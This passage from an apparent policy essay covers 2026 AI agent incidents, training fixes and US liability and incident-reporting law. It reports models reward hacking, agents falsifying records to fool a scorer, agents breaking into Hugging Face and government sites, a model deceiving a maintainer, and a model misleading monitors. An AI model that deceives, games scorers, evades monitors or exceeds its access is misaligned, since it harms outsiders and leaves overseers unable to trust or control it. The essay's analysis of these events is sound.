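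To address misalignment, Anthropic has to change what training rewards. This work is slower, and it began before the July incidents. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after finding signs of reward hacking. For roughly a month from April, it froze all changes to its training tasks, rebuilt the system that runs them and reviewed the tasks again. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and misconfiguration, and put those back only after fixing them. After the incidents, it developed the tests for biased reasoning described earlier.

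Even this left gaps. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors, so flawed tasks stayed in training. Better training also doesn't change a model that customers are already using. Since Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, the company cannot be sure it has removed whatever caused it.

| Explanation | Main remedies | Cost | What remains |
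|---|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | Sealed environments, live monitoring, explicit limits in the prompt | Paused evaluations and more checks for every tester | The model's tendency, wherever else people use it |
| Misalignment | Repaired training tasks, rewards for respecting limits, new tests | About a month without changes to training tasks, and possibly a less useful model | Models already in use, and causes that nobody has found |

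Some measures belong to both rows. After the incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, mainly to add a version of the escape monitor. It had to modify the monitor to avoid teaching the model to evade it, a problem OpenAI's researchers had encountered when they penalised a model's reasoning. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to finish it. This is an operational precaution, but it relies on a prediction about what the agent will pursue.

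Developers can also commit broadly to security and still not check the right places. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It later concluded that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, where the July incidents occurred.

### Reasons not to look

A company can't fix a problem it doesn't know about, and each category gives it a different reason to avoid finding out. In a negligence case, a victim can use the company's records to show that it knew of a danger. A company that never searches its transcripts avoids creating that evidence, though a court may still ask what it should have known. If liability depends on the agent's intent, the most damaging evidence may be in the reasoning traces, which gives the company a reason to delete them early. At a Senate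 hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended preserving the traces, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Strict liability gives a company much more reason to search for faults than to disclose what it finds. The company is liable whether or not it knew about a fault, and searching can save it money by preventing the next incident. Disclosure, however, can increase what it pays. Suppose a search turns up four past break-ins that each cost a stranger $1 million, and only one victim would ever have traced the harm to the company. The company pays $1 million if it quietly fixes the fault and $4 million if it informs all four victims.

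Companies have nevertheless looked for such incidents and disclosed them. In late September, *OpenAI Says Its Agents Interacted in 'Unexpected Ways' With Government Sites* (Ruskin, 2026) reported that an internal review at OpenAI had found its agents interacting with several US government websites, including two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission and one with Census Bureau data. The phrase "unexpected ways" fits a defect, a design choice or a decision equally well. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) described the disclosure less neutrally, as the latest in a string of incidents of AI going rogue. Such disclosures show that the incentive to stay silent is not overwhelming, but not how many incidents remain undisclosed.

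There is better evidence that such worries affect outside inquiries. When METR drafted its report on the Hugging Face attack, the worry that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" affected its judgement calls. METR depends on good working relationships with the companies it examines. OpenAI commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits in response.

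METR did not identify any finding that it had softened, and the effect may have been small. If such pressure affects classification, it probably does so through emphasis and tone, which partly determine whether an incident sounds like a technical fault or a model's misconduct. If a company can decline to invite an investigator back, the investigator has a reason to choose the milder description when the evidence supports two. Giving investigators a legal right of access would weaken that reason.

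Legislators could also reward openness. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, contrasts the "stick" of ordinary liability with the "carrot" of immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose their practices. Immunity might produce more candid reports, but it would leave victims uncompensated and remove much of companies' financial incentive to be careful. A narrower rule could stop victims from using a company's incident report as evidence against it but still let them sue and prove the facts another way. Rule 407 already gives similar protection to safety measures taken after an injury.

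### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law covers four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident;
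- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Nobody reported a death or injury in the 2026 testing incidents, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Only the rule on deception could plausibly apply, and whether it does depends heavily on how the behavior is classified. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI could describe this as cheating on a test if it was reward hacking, but might have to report it if it was deception intended to defeat monitoring and also showed a greater catastrophic risk.

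Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer in AISI's tests, but the law covers only deception of the developer. In Anthropic's package incident, the model's reasoning misled a monitor that Anthropic tried afterwards, but Anthropic did not find that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. The law probably doesn't treat a model as deceptive if it sincerely reaches a convenient conclusion, but it may if the model writes a false excuse for its monitors. To decide whether to report an incident, the developer would have to determine whether the model believed its own reasoning, which was the hardest question for investigators to answer.

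New York's legislature first passed a broader definition in its RAISE Act in 2025. It covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, if either clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, OpenAI would have faced much the same reporting question whether it blamed its agents or its safeguards for the attack on Hugging Face. Later amendments largely replaced that wording with definitions like California's. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for a report.

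A law could prevent most of this difficulty by requiring a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to a stranger's system, whatever the reason. Regulators would receive more reports of minor incidents, but developers could not avoid reporting an incident by choosing a milder explanation for it.

Federal proposals vary in how much they require. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representative Lori Trahan worked on before her liability proposal, would require large developers to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators and undergo outside audits, according to her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would require secure testing before release but make incident reporting voluntary.

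### Three bets in Washington

The main federal approaches to liability rest on different predictions about what will change developers' behaviour. The table applies each approach to the developer that earns 30 cents a task, assuming that its agent's errors harm outsiders.

| Approach | Does a careful developer pay? | What the developer does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | No | Keeps deploying | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
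| Trahan's CLAIM Act | Yes | Stops, raises its price or finds a cheaper precaution | Draft released on 7 October 2026 |
| Existing law | Usually not | Keeps deploying | The administration's current policy |

**The Hawley and Murphy bill.** The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the federal hacking law. As 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Operators would be liable for reckless use. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both, and Murphy has said executives could go to jail.

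The bill's main advantage is that it closes the gap in hacking law without depending on what the agent intended. It also makes clear where developers should concentrate. Hawley called agents "a product" at the hearing, but his bill treats hacking by agents as a matter of design choices, because its test is what the developer did to prevent the hacking.

A developer with reasonable safeguards would pay nothing for the harm its agents still caused, so the bill would not discourage it from running too many risky agents. The bill would also do little to help people whose agents delete data without hacking anything. A developer that tests its model's hacking skills gains knowledge that could make it liable, which gives it a reason not to test. The words "should have known" weaken that reason, but the threat of prosecution might still make companies slower to disclose what they find.

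Hawley announced the bill on 29 September, and Graham reported two days later that the senators had introduced it. It has sponsors from both parties, but Roll Call describes Hawley's position as at odds with the White House and much of his own party. At the hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Hawley has also backed a broader approach with Senator Dick Durbin in the AI LEAD Act, a product liability bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, that bill would rely on liability to make developers design safer products, rather than prescribe particular steps.

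Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Since developers would pay even after taking reasonable care, they would have to consider how much to deploy as well as how carefully. Shavell's argument for strict liability is strongest for harm to third parties, because they cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy a risky agent.

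Strict liability also avoids many of the problems of proof described earlier. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supports it for catastrophic harm and calls proving negligence or a defect an impossible burden for victims. It adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the model. At the Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

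The objections to strict liability are that developers might withdraw agents whose wider benefits exceed their harms, and that deployers might become careless if somebody else always paid. A court could reduce the second problem by making a careless deployer share the cost. Strict liability would still leave victims unpaid when a developer had too little money, and it would not by itself make companies disclose incidents that nobody else had noticed.

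Trahan released the proposal as a draft, not a formal bill. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day. Congress had enacted neither the CLAIM Act nor the Hawley and Murphy bill by early December 2026.

The Trump administration is relying on existing law to give developers enough reason to be careful. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". This approach needs no new legislation and lets courts adapt to a technology that changes quickly. Although Ohm also wants strict liability, he told senators that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. States can also fill gaps, as California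 did when AB 316 ruled out an AI's autonomy as a defence in itself.

But Bessent's statement is closer to strict liability than to the law the administration relies on. In most American negligence and design-defect cases, creators are liable only if they could reasonably have acted differently. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) finds few precedents on who pays for an agent's actions or how careful companies must be. Until courts decide more cases, developers can only guess what they will owe, and a company that expects to win has little reason to change. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues that liability could make companies answer for their agents, but only if legislators or courts change the rules.

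After Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing, the White House's AI task force warned on 9 October that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. It threatened unspecified consequences for delay. But nine days earlier, Ohm had told senators that the law did not require AI companies to report that someone had hacked their most advanced models or that hostile forces had used them. The threat may make the next company report sooner, but only if that company has searched its records for incidents.
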